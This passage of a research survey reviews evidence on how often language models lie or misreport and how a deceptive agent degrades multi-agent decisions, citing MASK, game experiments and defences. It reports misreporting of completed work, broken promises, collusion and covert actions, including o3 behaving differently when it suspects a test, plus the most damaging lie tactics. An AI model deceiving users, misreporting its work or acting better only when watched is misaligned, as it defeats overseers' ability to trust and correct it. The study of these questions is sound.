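"Belief" here means only a stable answer to neutral questions. Such answers are worth taking seriously partly because models use the same facts in other contexts. A model that names Paris as the capital of France will also give directions to Paris when a traveller asks the way to the capital. Larger models pass the consistency checks more often. But a model that told the same lie in every neutral conversation would pass them too, and MASK would record it as honest but mistaken, because the method can detect only lies that depend on the situation.

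*AI Deception* (2025), a survey of the field, proposes a definition of deception that doesn't require an intention to mislead. A signal is deceptive if the receiver forms a belief that differs from the sender's and reasonably acts on it in a way that may benefit the sender. A tester using this definition can ignore the sender's intentions but still has to know what the sender believes.

The MASK paper checked its automatic labels in two ways. It compared them with human labels on 150 examples, and the two agreed on 86.4%. It also asked GPT-4o afterwards whether it had lied, using a prompt meant to remove the pressure to lie, and the answers matched the automatic labels 83.6% of the time. The labels are accurate enough to show that a model lies in about half of the examples. They are less reliable when a model seems to lie in only 5%, because labelling errors could then outnumber the lies,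 although such errors may be rarer for a model that seldom lies.

### Lying rates under pressure

The original MASK study tested 30 models on 1,500 examples. Among the ten models whose rates it lists, the share of examples in which the model lied ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Scale Labs' public ranking, *MASK*, uses only the 500 examples that the researchers have kept private so that developers cannot train models on them. Its scores imply the lying rates below, where "Thinking" marks a version that reasons at length before it answers.

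| Model | Examples on which the model lied |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Thinking) | 4.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Thinking) | 17.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.7% |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 39.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental | 44.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 (March 2025) | 55.5% |

More recent Claude models also score well. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of test results from Claude's developer, Anthropic, gives MASK honesty rates of 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. If Anthropic scored the test in the usual way, these models lied on about 5%, 10% and 11% of examples.

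The usual score counts every response that isn't a lie as honest, including evasive answers and cases where the model has no stable belief. Scale Labs puts such cases at about 25% to 35%. In the original study, no model shown was openly honest on more than 46% of examples. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied on 26.6%, so lies made up at least 37% of the cases in which it had a belief and gave a clear answer. For a group whose members must all vote yes or no, that share is closer to λ than the 26.6% is. Evasion can also mislead, and *The MASK Benchmark* acknowledges that its scoring groups lies of omission with harmless refusals to answer.

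The choice of examples also raises the rates. People wrote the pressure prompts to make models lie, and tested them on seven particular models as they wrote. A rate of 27% therefore measures lying in situations designed to provoke it, and gives little indication of how often such situations arise.

Developers also report on honesty in system cards, the documents they publish about new models. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, the card for that model describes a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's internal use of Codex, its coding agent. In that simulation, GPT-6 Astra was much less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to claim it had completed work it had not done. The simulated tasks are closer to ordinary use than a pressure prompt is, but the comparison doesn't give either model's lying rate, and a false claim to have finished a task may be an honest mistake.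 Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties, which is too general to translate into a value of λ.

Comparing scores across system cards can mislead, because a change in a model's score may reflect a change in the test. For example, OpenAI (2026) updated some of its alignment tests in September and added GPT-6 Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix.

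### Plans, announcements and actions

Another way to detect misreports is to compare what a model writes in private with what it tells others. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had groups of five AI agents play six games from economics. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, told the others what it would do, and chose an action. The agents then saw what everyone had done and rated how much they trusted one another. Each group played ten rounds, and twenty groups played each game.

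In the Diner's Dilemma, for example, five diners split a bill equally. An expensive dish is worth $10 to the diner and costs $8, while a cheap one is worth $5 and costs $2. Ordering the expensive dish gives a diner $5 more enjoyment and adds only $1.20 to their share of the bill, so each diner does better by ordering it. But if all five do so, each gains $2, compared with $3 if they all order the cheap one. A diner may therefore want to promise to order the cheap dish and then order the expensive one.

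An announcement that differs from the private plan is a misreport. An action that differs from the announcement breaks a promise, but the agent may have meant the promise and changed its mind after hearing the others. For groups of five copies of one model, each cell in the table gives the percentage of announcements that differed from the plan, followed by the percentage of actions that differed from the announcement. Both rates are calculated from 1,000 announcements in each case.

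| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 97 / 97 | 26 / 27 | 99 / 98 |
| El Farol Bar: going is worthwhile only if fewer than half go | 21 / 49 | 49 / 37 | 99 / 99 |
| Tragedy of the Commons: a lake collapses if the total catch is too large | 45 / 74 | 57 / 54 | 3 / 10 |
| Volunteer's Dilemma: everyone loses if nobody volunteers | 20 / 29 | 29 / 62 | 58 / 66 |
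| Public Goods: players share the benefit of what each contributes | 27 / 26 | 21 / 20 | 83 / 88 |
| Weakest Link: the reward depends on the lowest effort | 16 / 15 | 0 / 0 | 21 / 25 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that agents had mostly planned their broken promises in advance. This holds in most of the 17 cases with any broken promises, but in four of them the agents had planned fewer than half. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 had planned fewer than 5% of the promises it broke, so an observer who counted every broken promise as a misreport would greatly overestimate its misreporting.

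The private plans are not direct evidence of belief either. Models generate both plans and announcements as text, and Shi and colleagues accept that the text of a plan may not reflect the process that produces the model's choice. Agents also had instructions to maximise their own outcome and to state separately what they planned to do and what they would say, wording that may have suggested to some agents that the two could differ.

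### What changes the rate

The games differ in what an agent can gain by lying. In Weakest Link, all five players do best if everyone makes the maximum effort, so a false announcement usually gains nothing, and Claude Opus 4.6 never made one. The incentive was stronger in the Tragedy of the Commons, where the same model misreported its plan in 57% of cases. But incentives don't explain all misreporting. In the Diner's Dilemma, Llama 4 Maverick agents usually announced an expensive order and then placed a cheap one. They broke almost every promise but earned $2.99 each on average, compared with $2.00 for GPT-5.2 agents, which ordered expensive dishes.

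The rate of broken promises can also change as agents repeat a game. Every Claude agent broke its promise in the first round of the Diner's Dilemma, but only 6% did so in the second. Their earnings stayed at about $2, so they had not become more cooperative. They still ordered expensive dishes but had mostly stopped promising not to. For GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma, broken promises rose from 10% in the first round to over 30% later. A one-round test using these two games would have ranked the two models in the wrong order for the rounds that followed.

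A model's deception rate in the same game can change depending on the other players. Claude Opus 4.6 was perfectly honest in Weakest Link when it played with copies of itself. When one Claude agent played with four GPT-5.2 agents, its deception rate was 60% if it announced first and 13% if it announced last.

Instructions can raise or lower how often AI systems lie. In most MASK categories, between 15% and 25% of the pressure prompts directly ask for a false statement, as do about half of the prompts about disinformation. Some of the measured lying is therefore obedience, and would depend on who was giving the instructions. In the MASK experiments, adding an instruction to be honest raised the honesty scores of two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, by 12.2% and 8.8%, but both still lied often.

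Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power knew more facts but tended to be less honest under pressure. Reasoning before answering had no consistent effect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied less when it reasoned first, as the earlier table shows, but o3-mini lied in about half of the examples whether it reasoned a little or a lot.

A model may also behave differently if it recognises that someone is testing it. The MASK researchers avoided names such as "John Doe" and "ABC Company" because such names make a prompt look like a test in which no one would really be deceived. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, studied the effect directly in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They measured "covert actions", a broader category than misreporting that includes secretly breaking rules and deliberately doing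 badly in a test.

Researchers trained OpenAI's model o3 to reason about rules against covert actions before acting. Across 26 evaluations with more than 180 different environments, its rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers increased this awareness and more common when they reduced it, so they could not rule out that some of the improvement came from the model recognising tests.

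### Why a test rate does not carry over to ordinary use

A lying rate is an average over situations, so it depends on how common each situation is. Suppose a model lies on 40% of questions when it is under pressure and on 1% otherwise. If 5% of the minister's questions put it under pressure, it lies on about 3% of them overall. If half do, it lies on about 20%. A benchmark made up only of pressure prompts would give 40%. All three figures are correct, but the minister can't convert one into another without knowing how often the pressure occurs.

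If a model can tell when it is being tested, the measured rate of lying can be too low. Suppose a model lies on 1% of questions when it thinks it is in a test and on 20% when it doesn't. If it recognises 90% of tests and mistakes 10% of real questions for tests, testers will measure a rate of about 3%, but the model will lie to the minister about 18% of the time. Asking more test questions would make the 3% estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 18%.

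The measured rates of real models vary just as much. Claude Opus 4.6 lied on about 10% of MASK examples but misreported its plan in 0% to 57% of announcements, depending on the game. Llama 4 Maverick lied on half of the MASK examples, and its rates in the games ranged from 3% to 99%. Shi and colleagues warn against citing their rates as estimates of deception in deployed systems outside the conditions they tested.

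Shi (2026), in *The Structure of Deception*, also tested agents in a simulation where they gathered resources and could say what they liked. When they planned to deceive in this setting, they kept quiet about what they knew. A lying rate calculated by classifying each message as true or false misses this kind of deception, because there is no message to classify.

New evidence from outside the planned measurements can also lead a developer to revise conclusions it drew from earlier tests. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The rating is not a measure of honesty.

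### Errors that models share

Even if every model were honest, a group of them could fail together by making the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how alike models' mistakes are. They used 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from HELM, a Stanford collection of test results, and 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions from a ranking on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models.

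Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. To remove this effect, Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong, and counted how often the models chose the same wrong answer.

| | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement when both are wrong | 60% | 42% |
| Agreement expected if wrong answers were random | 33% | 13% |
| Pairs of models above the random level | 97.5% | 100% |

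Random guessing is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If a question's three wrong answers attract 70%, 20% and 10% of mistakes, two models that err independently would choose the same wrong answer 54% of the time when both are wrong. The gap between 33% and 60% therefore doesn't show how much of the agreement comes from similar training. But some pairs agree too often for tempting answers to be the likely explanation. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the companies have announced no direct connection between them.

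When two models were both wrong, they agreed more often if they came from the same company, by about two percentage points on HELM and seven on Hugging Face. Sharing an architecture, or underlying design, added almost eight points on Hugging Face. More accurate models also agreed more often when they were wrong. On HELM, the statistical model predicts 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74% if both are one standard deviation above average. On Hugging Face, the same difference in accuracy adds about five points.

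The minister might therefore gain less than expected by choosing the best model from each of several companies. But more accurate models make fewer mistakes, and the remaining ones may be mostly on questions where one wrong answer is especially plausible. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, and that some questions are harder than others.

This agreement rate measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, whereas the error correlation ρ measures whether they tend to be wrong on the same questions. If a question has only two possible answers, two models that are both wrong always agree, so the agreement rate would be 100% whatever the value of ρ. Calculating ρ requires knowing how often each model is wrong and how often both are wrong on the same question. If two models are each wrong on 20% of questions and their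 errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 4% of questions. If both are wrong on 12%, ρ is 0.5.

A third dataset provides a measure closer to ρ. Twenty models rated how well 60 résumés matched 30 job descriptions, and Kim and colleagues compared 450 of the ratings with human ones. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the gaps between their ratings and the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. Some of that correlation may come from errors in the human ratings, because a mistaken human rating shifts every model's gap in the same direction.

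A simulation with the same models shows how shared judgements can affect people. Each of twenty firms interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model rated highest. If the firms had chosen independently, fewer than 1% of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm used one of the twenty models, picked at random, about 20% received none, although some of them may have been unsuitable for the job. Kohli's 2026 results, described earlier, also point to errors shared across model families.

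### Do models misreport together?

None of these results shows whether models lie on the same questions, because two models can make all the same mistakes without lying, or lie on the same questions while knowing every right answer. Better training data might correct a shared mistake, but it would not stop a model from lying about an answer it already knows.

Direct evidence about correlated misreporting is scarce. MASK gives all its models the same examples, but its published rates don't show which examples each model lied on. Grok 2 lied on 63.0% and DeepSeek-V3 on 53.5%, so both must have lied on at least 16.5% of examples, and could have done so on as many as 53.5%. If their lies were independent, the overlap would be about 34%. The actual overlap could be calculated from the individual results, but it might not apply elsewhere, because the prompts were written to find situations in which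 models lie.

There is more evidence about copies of one model. Copies share the same parameters, so whatever makes one more likely to lie makes the others more likely to lie too. They can still give different answers, because language models choose their words partly at random and each copy may have seen different messages. Suppose that a model lies with probability λ(x) on question x, and that its copies answer independently once they have the question. Across many questions with an average lying rate of λ, the correlation between two copies' lies is

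variance of λ(x) / (λ(1 − λ)).

If the model has a 10% chance of lying on every question, the correlation between its copies' lies is zero, and five copies all lie on one question in 100,000. If it always lies on a particular tenth of questions and never on the others, the correlation is 1, and all five lie on a tenth of questions. Both models have the same average lying rate, so measuring only that rate in one copy would not distinguish them.

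The games roughly show where real models fall between these extremes. The next table applies the formula to the misreporting rates above, treating each game as one type of question and all six types as equally common. For two different models, the calculation uses how much their rates rise and fall together across the games.

| Pair | Estimated correlation between misreports |
|---|---|
| Two copies of Llama 4 Maverick | 0.58 |
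| Two copies of GPT-5.2 | 0.33 |
| Two copies of Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick | 0.00 |

On these figures, copies of one model are more likely to misreport together than different models are. The estimates come from only six games, so the differences between models could change a lot with another set. They concern announcements about the agents' own plans, not about facts in the world. They also leave out any tendency of copies to misreport in the same rounds of one game, which would make the true correlations higher.

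In the first round of the Volunteer's Dilemma, AI agents failed together. If nobody volunteers, each of the five players loses $5. Otherwise, a player who volunteers gets nothing and the others get $1 each. Claude and Llama agents lost $5 each on average, which means that nobody volunteered in any of the twenty groups of either model. Yet 60% of the Claude agents and 98% of the Llama agents had announced that they would. If each agent had independently volunteered just one time in five, about two thirds of the groups would have had a volunteer. A plausible explanation is that each agent heard others promise to volunteer and decided that it didn't need to, which would have been harmless if only one agent in the group had done so.

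Copies may also share the ability to recognise a test. If a style of question makes one copy behave honestly, it will probably do the same to the others, so five copies could all pass the minister's checks and then all lie about the dam. Testing more copies would not reveal the problem. The minister would learn more by varying the questions, especially the features that might trigger a lie, and recording which copies and models change their answers together.

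## What happens when a group of language models contains a deceiver?

It is hard to predict when a model will lie without being told to, so in most experiments on deception in groups, researchers instruct one or more agents to mislead the others. They then compare the group's answers with those of an honest group. This measures how much harm a deceiver does, but not how often one will appear.

Early experiments used weaker models. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) studied groups of coding agents in which some members introduced errors. It proposed letting every agent challenge the messages it receives and adding an inspector to review and correct messages. *The Traitors* (Curvo, 2025) had ten agents play a game in which three secret traitors try to avoid being voted out. When GPT-4o played every role, 93% of the traitors survived, and only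 10% of the honest players' votes were against a traitor. Random votes in the first round would have picked a traitor more than a third of the time. When DeepSeek-V3 played every role, 56% of honest votes were against a traitor. Each model played only ten games, so these figures are very uncertain.

### Evidence divided among five agents

*When Truth Is Distributed* (Yan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) studies groups that can find the answer only by pooling evidence. It uses 120 short stories in which characters move an object. Five agents play the characters, and none sees every move. In one story, a turnip starts in a green pantry and goes to a blue box, then to a green bottle, then back to the pantry. Only Hannah and Lucas see the last move, and Lucas can't tell from what he saw that it was the last.

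The agents share testimony about what they saw and then hold three rounds of public discussion. Each agent privately states where it thinks the object is, or answers "unknown", before and after reading the testimony and after each round.

Each story ran twice with each of three models, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5. All five agents in a group used the same model. In the honest run, everyone reported what they had seen. In the deceptive run, one of the two agents who saw the last move knew the right answer but gave a false account pointing to another location, the decoy. The other four were honest, and their combined evidence was enough to find the object if they ignored the deceiver. A majority meant at least three of the four honest agents.

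| Outcome after the last round | Honest runs | Runs with one deceiver |
|---|---|---|
| Correct majority | 72.5% | 14.2% |
| Majority for the decoy | 4.4% | 43.3% |
| No majority, or a majority for "unknown" | 22.5% | 42.2% |
| Majority for another location | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Grok-4.5 groups did best in the honest runs and worst in the deceptive ones, where they reached a correct majority 79 percentage points less often. A group's accuracy when everyone is honest is therefore a poor guide to how well it resists deception.

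The fall in correct majorities exaggerates how gullible the agents were. Yan and colleagues told the agents that at most one participant might be unreliable, and made sure that every deceptive story had two coherent explanations. Either the deceiver was unreliable and the object was in its true location, or the honest witness to the last move was unreliable and the object was at the decoy. The evidence did not settle which, so a careful agent would have answered "unknown", and some of the groups without a majority may have reasoned well. The rise in decoy majorities, from 4% to 43%, is a clearer sign of failure.

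Most of the damage came before any discussion. When agents had only their own evidence, over three quarters of their answers were "unknown" in both conditions. Once they had read the testimony, the gap in correct majorities between honest and deceptive runs was already about 85% of its final size. Discussion then increased correct majorities by 11 percentage points in the honest runs but by only about 2 in the deceptive runs, where it increased decoy majorities by 16.

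### How the lie spread

In the deceptive runs, the three agents who had not seen the last move cited the deceiver's testimony and the honest witness's about equally often. But 70.7% of their statements endorsed the location the deceiver gave, and only 25.4% endorsed the one the honest witness gave.

Yan and colleagues also traced each statement to the testimony it relied on. Of the agents who relied only on the true testimony in the first round, 83% were also using the false testimony by the second, while only 38% of those who began with the false testimony started using the true one. Fewer than 45% of the agents who used both voted for the right location.

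They conclude that agents adopt false testimony more readily than true testimony. However, the lies in these stories had advantages unrelated to being false. In every story, one or two honest agents had last seen the object at the decoy location and truthfully said so. Mason, for example, saw the turnip go into the green bottle, and his report seemed to support Hannah's lie that it ended up there. Hannah also claimed that the turnip went back to the bottle after the move Lucas saw, and he could not rule that out.

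Invented moves like this one did the most damage of the three kinds of lie in the experiment. When deceivers claimed to have watched for longer than they had, groups mostly failed to reach a majority. Groups coped best when deceivers presented an old but true report as recent. This suggests a lie is most harmful when honest members partly support it and nobody can refute it.

### When the deceiver leaves or observers join

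In a further experiment with GPT-5.5, the key agent left before the discussion began. When it left without giving any testimony, the other four reached a correct majority in 93 of 120 stories. When it gave false testimony before leaving, they did so in only 37, about as many as when it stayed and kept lying. In the last round, honest agents still cited the false testimony 273 times and endorsed it 197 of those times. As in the Wikipedia simulation, expelling a liar was not enough if its claims stayed in the record.

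Yan and colleagues also added three observers who had seen none of the events and relied on the public record. When the observers read a finished discussion, a majority of them chose the correct answer in 32 of 120 cases, compared with 31 for the four honest participants. But a majority chose the decoy in only 18 cases, compared with 51 for the honest participants. When the observers joined the discussion, majorities for the decoy in the whole group fell by 90%, though majorities for the correct answer also became rarer.

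The observers prevented mistakes mainly by leaving the group undecided, which was reasonable because the evidence fitted two answers. Indecision would also suit the minister, who evacuates the valley when the advisers can't decide and loses far more by wrongly staying than by evacuating unnecessarily.

### One deceiver in a layered group

Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, tested a design called Mixture of Agents, which combines models' answers without a vote. Three models each answer a question, and three more read those answers and write their own. A seventh model, the aggregator, reads the second set and writes the final answer.

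One test used AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 requests. A judge model compares each answer with one from an older version of GPT-4, and the score is the share of comparisons won, adjusted for length. Llama 3.1 70B scored 38.1% alone and 49.2% as the aggregator of an honest group. When one agent in the second layer, Llama 3.1 405B, had instructions to argue for the opposite conclusion, the score fell to 37.9%, about the same as without a group. That was the largest model tested, and it lowered the score by 11 points, compared with 5 to 7 points for two smaller deceivers.

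In a similar group, the score fell from 48.3% with no deceivers to 43.8% with one, 38.1% with two and 24.7% with three. With three deceivers, every text the aggregator read came from a deceiver.

The other test used 500 hard multiple-choice questions about long passages, taken from the QuALITY dataset. The aggregator, Mixtral-8x22B, could not see the passage and depended on what the other agents wrote. The honest agents knew the right answer and argued for it without naming it. In the version where each agent saw only part of the passage, the group answered 92.8% of questions correctly when every agent was honest. One deceiver in the second layer reduced this to 44.3%, not far above the 37.9% that the aggregator scored without help.

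Wolf and colleagues also compared deceivers with misinformed agents. A misinformed agent received a wrong answer presented as correct and argued for it in good faith. A deceiver promoted the wrong answer, argued against the right one and could make up evidence. The table gives accuracy when all six agents could read the full passage and Llama 3.1 70B was the aggregator.

| Misleading agents out of six | Misinformed | Deceptive |
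|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.4% | 97.4% |
| 1 | 96.4% | 87.8% |
| 3 | 78.6% | 39.2% |
| 4 | 61.6% | 29.4% |
| 6 | 27.2% | 8.2% |

Deception did much more harm than honest mistakes by the same number of agents. Counting false answers would not reveal this difference, because the aggregator responds to how persuasive the arguments are.

Accuracy also depended on the deceivers' position. Three in the first layer reduced it to 23.2%, while three in the second reduced it only to 64.2%. Those in the second layer had read honest arguments, which made their own texts less misleading. When the researchers withheld the honest arguments from the deceivers, those closer to the aggregator did more damage.

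A larger aggregator helped on QuALITY, although Llama 3.1 405B was only slightly more robust than the 70B version. On AlpacaEval, one deceiver did about the same damage regardless of the aggregator's size.

### Filtering out the odd one

Wolf and colleagues first measured how accurate the group would be if it could remove the deceiver. The passage was split among the agents, so removing a deceptive or misinformed agent also removed its part of the text. Accuracy still rose by 15 to 45 percentage points.

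They then tested four defences that don't require knowing who the deceiver is. The table shows the results for the QuALITY group whose accuracy had fallen to 44%. The last column gives the share of lost accuracy each defence recovered.

| Defence | Accuracy | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Sort the second-layer texts into two clusters by similarity and tell the aggregator which is in which | 55% | 23% |
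| Have the aggregator answer from every possible subset of the texts, then take a majority vote | 61% | 35% |
| Have the aggregator answer from every subset, then pass it only the larger cluster of those answers | 80% | 75% |
| Discard the smaller cluster of texts before the aggregator sees them | 82% | 79% |

On AlpacaEval, the last two defences recovered the whole loss, bringing scores back to about 50%. The other two did not apply or were not tested there.

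A single deceiver could make the vote over subsets choose the wrong answer. Three texts form seven subsets, and the deceiver's text appears in four of them. If that text misled the aggregator every time, the wrong answer would win by four votes to three.

The two successful defences discard whatever differs from the majority. They did well against a single deceiver, the only case Wolf and colleagues tested. If two of the three second-layer agents told the same lie, the defences would probably discard the honest agent. They could also discard an honest agent that was right when the other two were mistaken.

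### Groups that fail to agree

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) used a task with no right answer. Each honest agent starts with a number from 0 to 50, and they must all agree on one of these numbers. In each round, each agent proposes a number, explains its choice and votes on whether to stop. The game ends when two thirds vote to stop, or after 50 rounds without a decision.

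Even without a deceiver, only 41.6% of 600 games ended in a valid agreement. The smaller model, Qwen3-8B, succeeded in 15.8% of its games and the larger, Qwen3-14B, in 67.4%. Success fell from 46.6% in groups of four agents to 33.3% in groups of sixteen. In games with no malicious agents, warning Qwen3-14B that some might be present cut its success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

When Berdoz and colleagues added between one and four deceivers to eight honest agents, valid agreement became even rarer. Groups usually ran out of time and seldom settled on an invalid result. The deceivers were instructed to prevent agreement, so these results don't show that deceivers can't steer a group. They could also vote to keep the game going. With four deceivers among twelve agents, a vote could end the game without their help only if all eight honest agents voted to stop. The study ran only 25 games for each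 group size, and all the deceivers followed the same strategy.

Much of the failure comes from the lack of a fixed procedure. The agents had a goal but had to work out the steps for themselves. Every agent saw the same proposals, so a rule such as "take the middle number" would have made the honest agents agree in one round, though sometimes on a deceiver's number. The guarantee for the Byzantine generals assumes that every loyal general follows set steps.

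### Letting each listener judge the answers

One way to combine answers is to give more weight to agents who say they are confident. A deceiver can exploit this by always claiming to be certain. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, propose a protocol called Self-Anchored Consensus, which ignores what agents say about their own confidence. It works as follows:

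1. Each agent answers the question and scores its own answer from 0 to 1.
2. Each agent sends its answer to its neighbours in a network, and scores the answers it receives.
3. It discards the lowest-scoring answers, up to a fixed number, but only if they score below its own.
4. It revises its answer using the remaining ones, and the agents repeat the exchange.

Each test ran for six rounds, and agents could discard up to three answers per round. Most groups had four strong agents, two weaker honest ones and one adversary. The group tested on HMMT-25, a set of competition mathematics problems, had four GPT-5.6 Sol agents and three adversaries. The next table compares the protocol with an earlier method based on self-reported confidence, in groups where all agents could communicate with each other. The two middle columns show how often a majority of the honest agents ended with the right answer.

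| Test | Self-reported confidence | Self-Anchored Consensus | Average strong agent before discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 problems from MATH | 49.0% | 78.0% | 81% |
| 30 commonsense questions | 16.7% | 83.3% | 83% |
| MATH-500 | 47.2% | 74.6% | 68% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 76.7% | 74% |
| HMMT-25 | 10.0% | 93.3% | 100% |

The new protocol did far better than the earlier method, and results were similar in two sparser networks. On the 100 MATH problems, the average accuracy of all seven agents rose by 0.4 to 3.0 points under the new protocol, depending on the network, but fell by 8.7 to 17.5 points under the earlier method.

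The last column shows that in most tests the protected group did about as well as one strong agent working alone, but it needed 91 language model calls per question instead of one. In the HMMT-25 test, the four honest agents outnumbered the adversaries, and each solved every problem before any discussion. A majority vote at the start would have been right every time, but six rounds of discussion reduced accuracy to 93.3%.

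The protocol depends on agents scoring answers accurately, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an overconfident agent could give its neighbours' correct answers low scores and discard them. Their adversaries only repeated stored answers from a weaker model and claimed full confidence. A strong model may easily spot such answers, but a skilled liar's carefully written false proof could be harder to detect.

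### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in who holds the evidence, who makes the final decision and what the deceiver is trying to do.

| Experiment | Evidence | Who decides | Deceiver's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | Divided among the agents | Honest agents, by private vote after discussion | Defend a false location |
| Wolf and colleagues, QuALITY | Available to all except the aggregator, or divided | One aggregator | Argue for a wrong answer |
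| Berdoz and colleagues | None, as no answer is right | All agents, by voting to stop | Prevent agreement |
| Lee and colleagues | The same problem for all | Honest agents, by majority after discussion | Repeat weak answers with false confidence |

A vote before discussion protects the group from persuasion if each agent can answer the question alone, as the four GPT-5.6 Sol agents could. But in the stories about moved objects, the agents had to rely on testimony to answer, so an early vote would have produced mostly "unknown", and a false statement could do much more damage.

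How a group combines its answers also limits what a deceiver can do. The honest agents in the QuALITY experiment knew the right answer, so if the three second-layer agents had voted, the two honest ones would have outvoted a single deceiver. The aggregator instead read all three arguments, and one misleading argument could outweigh two honest ones. Voting is less suitable for open-ended requests like those in AlpacaEval, where no two answers are the same.

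*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) proposes a method for choosing among such answers without discussion. "Worker" agents answer separately, and "evaluator" agents score each answer on five criteria, such as whether it contradicts known facts. The system then combines the scores using a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance from all the evaluators' scores. Suppose there is only one criterion, three honest evaluators give an answer 15 out of 20, and two dishonest ones give it 0. The average would be 9, but the median would be 15. The method assumes that most workers and most evaluators are honest. Because the workers never talk to one another, the method would not help with a question whose evidence is divided among them.

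Voting offers little protection if everyone has seen the same misleading evidence. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents would accept rumours after seeing selected evidence that was true but did not establish them. In groups of five agents, the majority accepted between 59.6% and 75.0% of the rumours, depending on the models. A separate judge model, which saw the evidence and the five agents' reports, accepted between 57.7% and 69.5%. A check for lies in the evidence would have found nothing, because every statement was true.

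### Deceivers who lie every time

In the main experiments with instructed deceivers, the deceiver misleads the group in every run. Lee and colleagues define a Byzantine agent as one that departs from ideal behaviour in at least one round, which would include an agent that lies only sometimes, but the adversaries they tested were unreliable throughout. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* comes closer to varying the lying rate, because it varies the rate of errors in code. However, researchers introduced those errors deliberately, so the experiments don't test an agent that chooses to lie on some tasks and not others.

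The results for constant deceivers give a rough estimate for a part-time liar, because each story in Yan and colleagues' experiment is a separate run and the agents remember nothing from earlier ones. If the deceiver lied in a random tenth of the stories, the group would reach a correct majority in about 67% of all stories. If it lied in half, the figure would be about 43%.

The GPT-5.5 groups did about as well when the key agent left without testifying as when it was honest. For those groups, excluding the agent would be better than tolerating even occasional lies. That would not be true if the agent had evidence nobody else could supply.

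Agents that remembered earlier stories might do better or worse than this estimate. They could learn to distrust a member whose claims had proved false. They could also come to trust a member who told the truth whenever they could check, and then believe its one important lie. An experiment would need to give the agents a shared history and vary the lying rate to find out which happens more often.

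### From instructed to unprompted deception

Experiments with instructed deceivers show much more about how listeners react to lies than about how liars behave. Listeners see only the message, so a lie should do about the same damage whether or not the model was instructed to tell it. But in the stories about moved objects, the deceiver chose from a fixed set of false claims and could not change its account during the discussion. A model lying for its own reasons might choose a more convincing lie, or give itself away by being inconsistent.

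Some experiments test whether agents misreport when they have a reason to. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), one agent told another how much several targets were worth, and the second agent chose a target based on that report. The first agent could keep better targets for itself by inflating the value of poor ones. It misreported in every run, and on average it gave false values for 56.2% of the targets. The paper attributes this to competing pressures in the task.

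Language models can be dishonest without explicit permission to lie, but permission can make dishonesty more common. In the sustainability game in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), 44% of agents' announcements about their next move did not match what they did when they had no permission to lie, compared with 65% when they had permission. The 44% figure probably overstates deliberate misreporting, because a broken promise is not always a misreport. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) found that most of the models it tested usually broke promises without recognising that they were doing so.

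*When Agents Collude* (2026) tested seven models under pressure to misbehave, and all seven produced more deceptive reports in groups than alone. For Llama-3.3-70B, the rate at which an agent misbehaved, hid it and kept up the deception rose from 23.5% alone to 75.8% in groups. Adding more agents to a group may matter less. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, overall lying rates differed by less than 3.3 percentage points between groups of three and groups of five.

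Tests of a single model may therefore underestimate how often it will lie in a group. The same pressure may also act on every member, whereas most experiments with instructed deceivers keep most of the group honest. Defences that discard the minority view, or that assume most evaluators are honest, could then favour the false answer over the honest one.

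## What does agreement among several AI systems show?

A user who puts one question to several AI systems usually sees only their answers. The user doesn't know what share of the systems are part-time liars (f), how often those systems lie (λ), or whether they would lie about this question. How strongly agreement supports an answer therefore depends on how likely the user thinks different values of f and λ are, and how likely the question is to be one they would lie about, in the user's view.

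### Unknown proportions of liars

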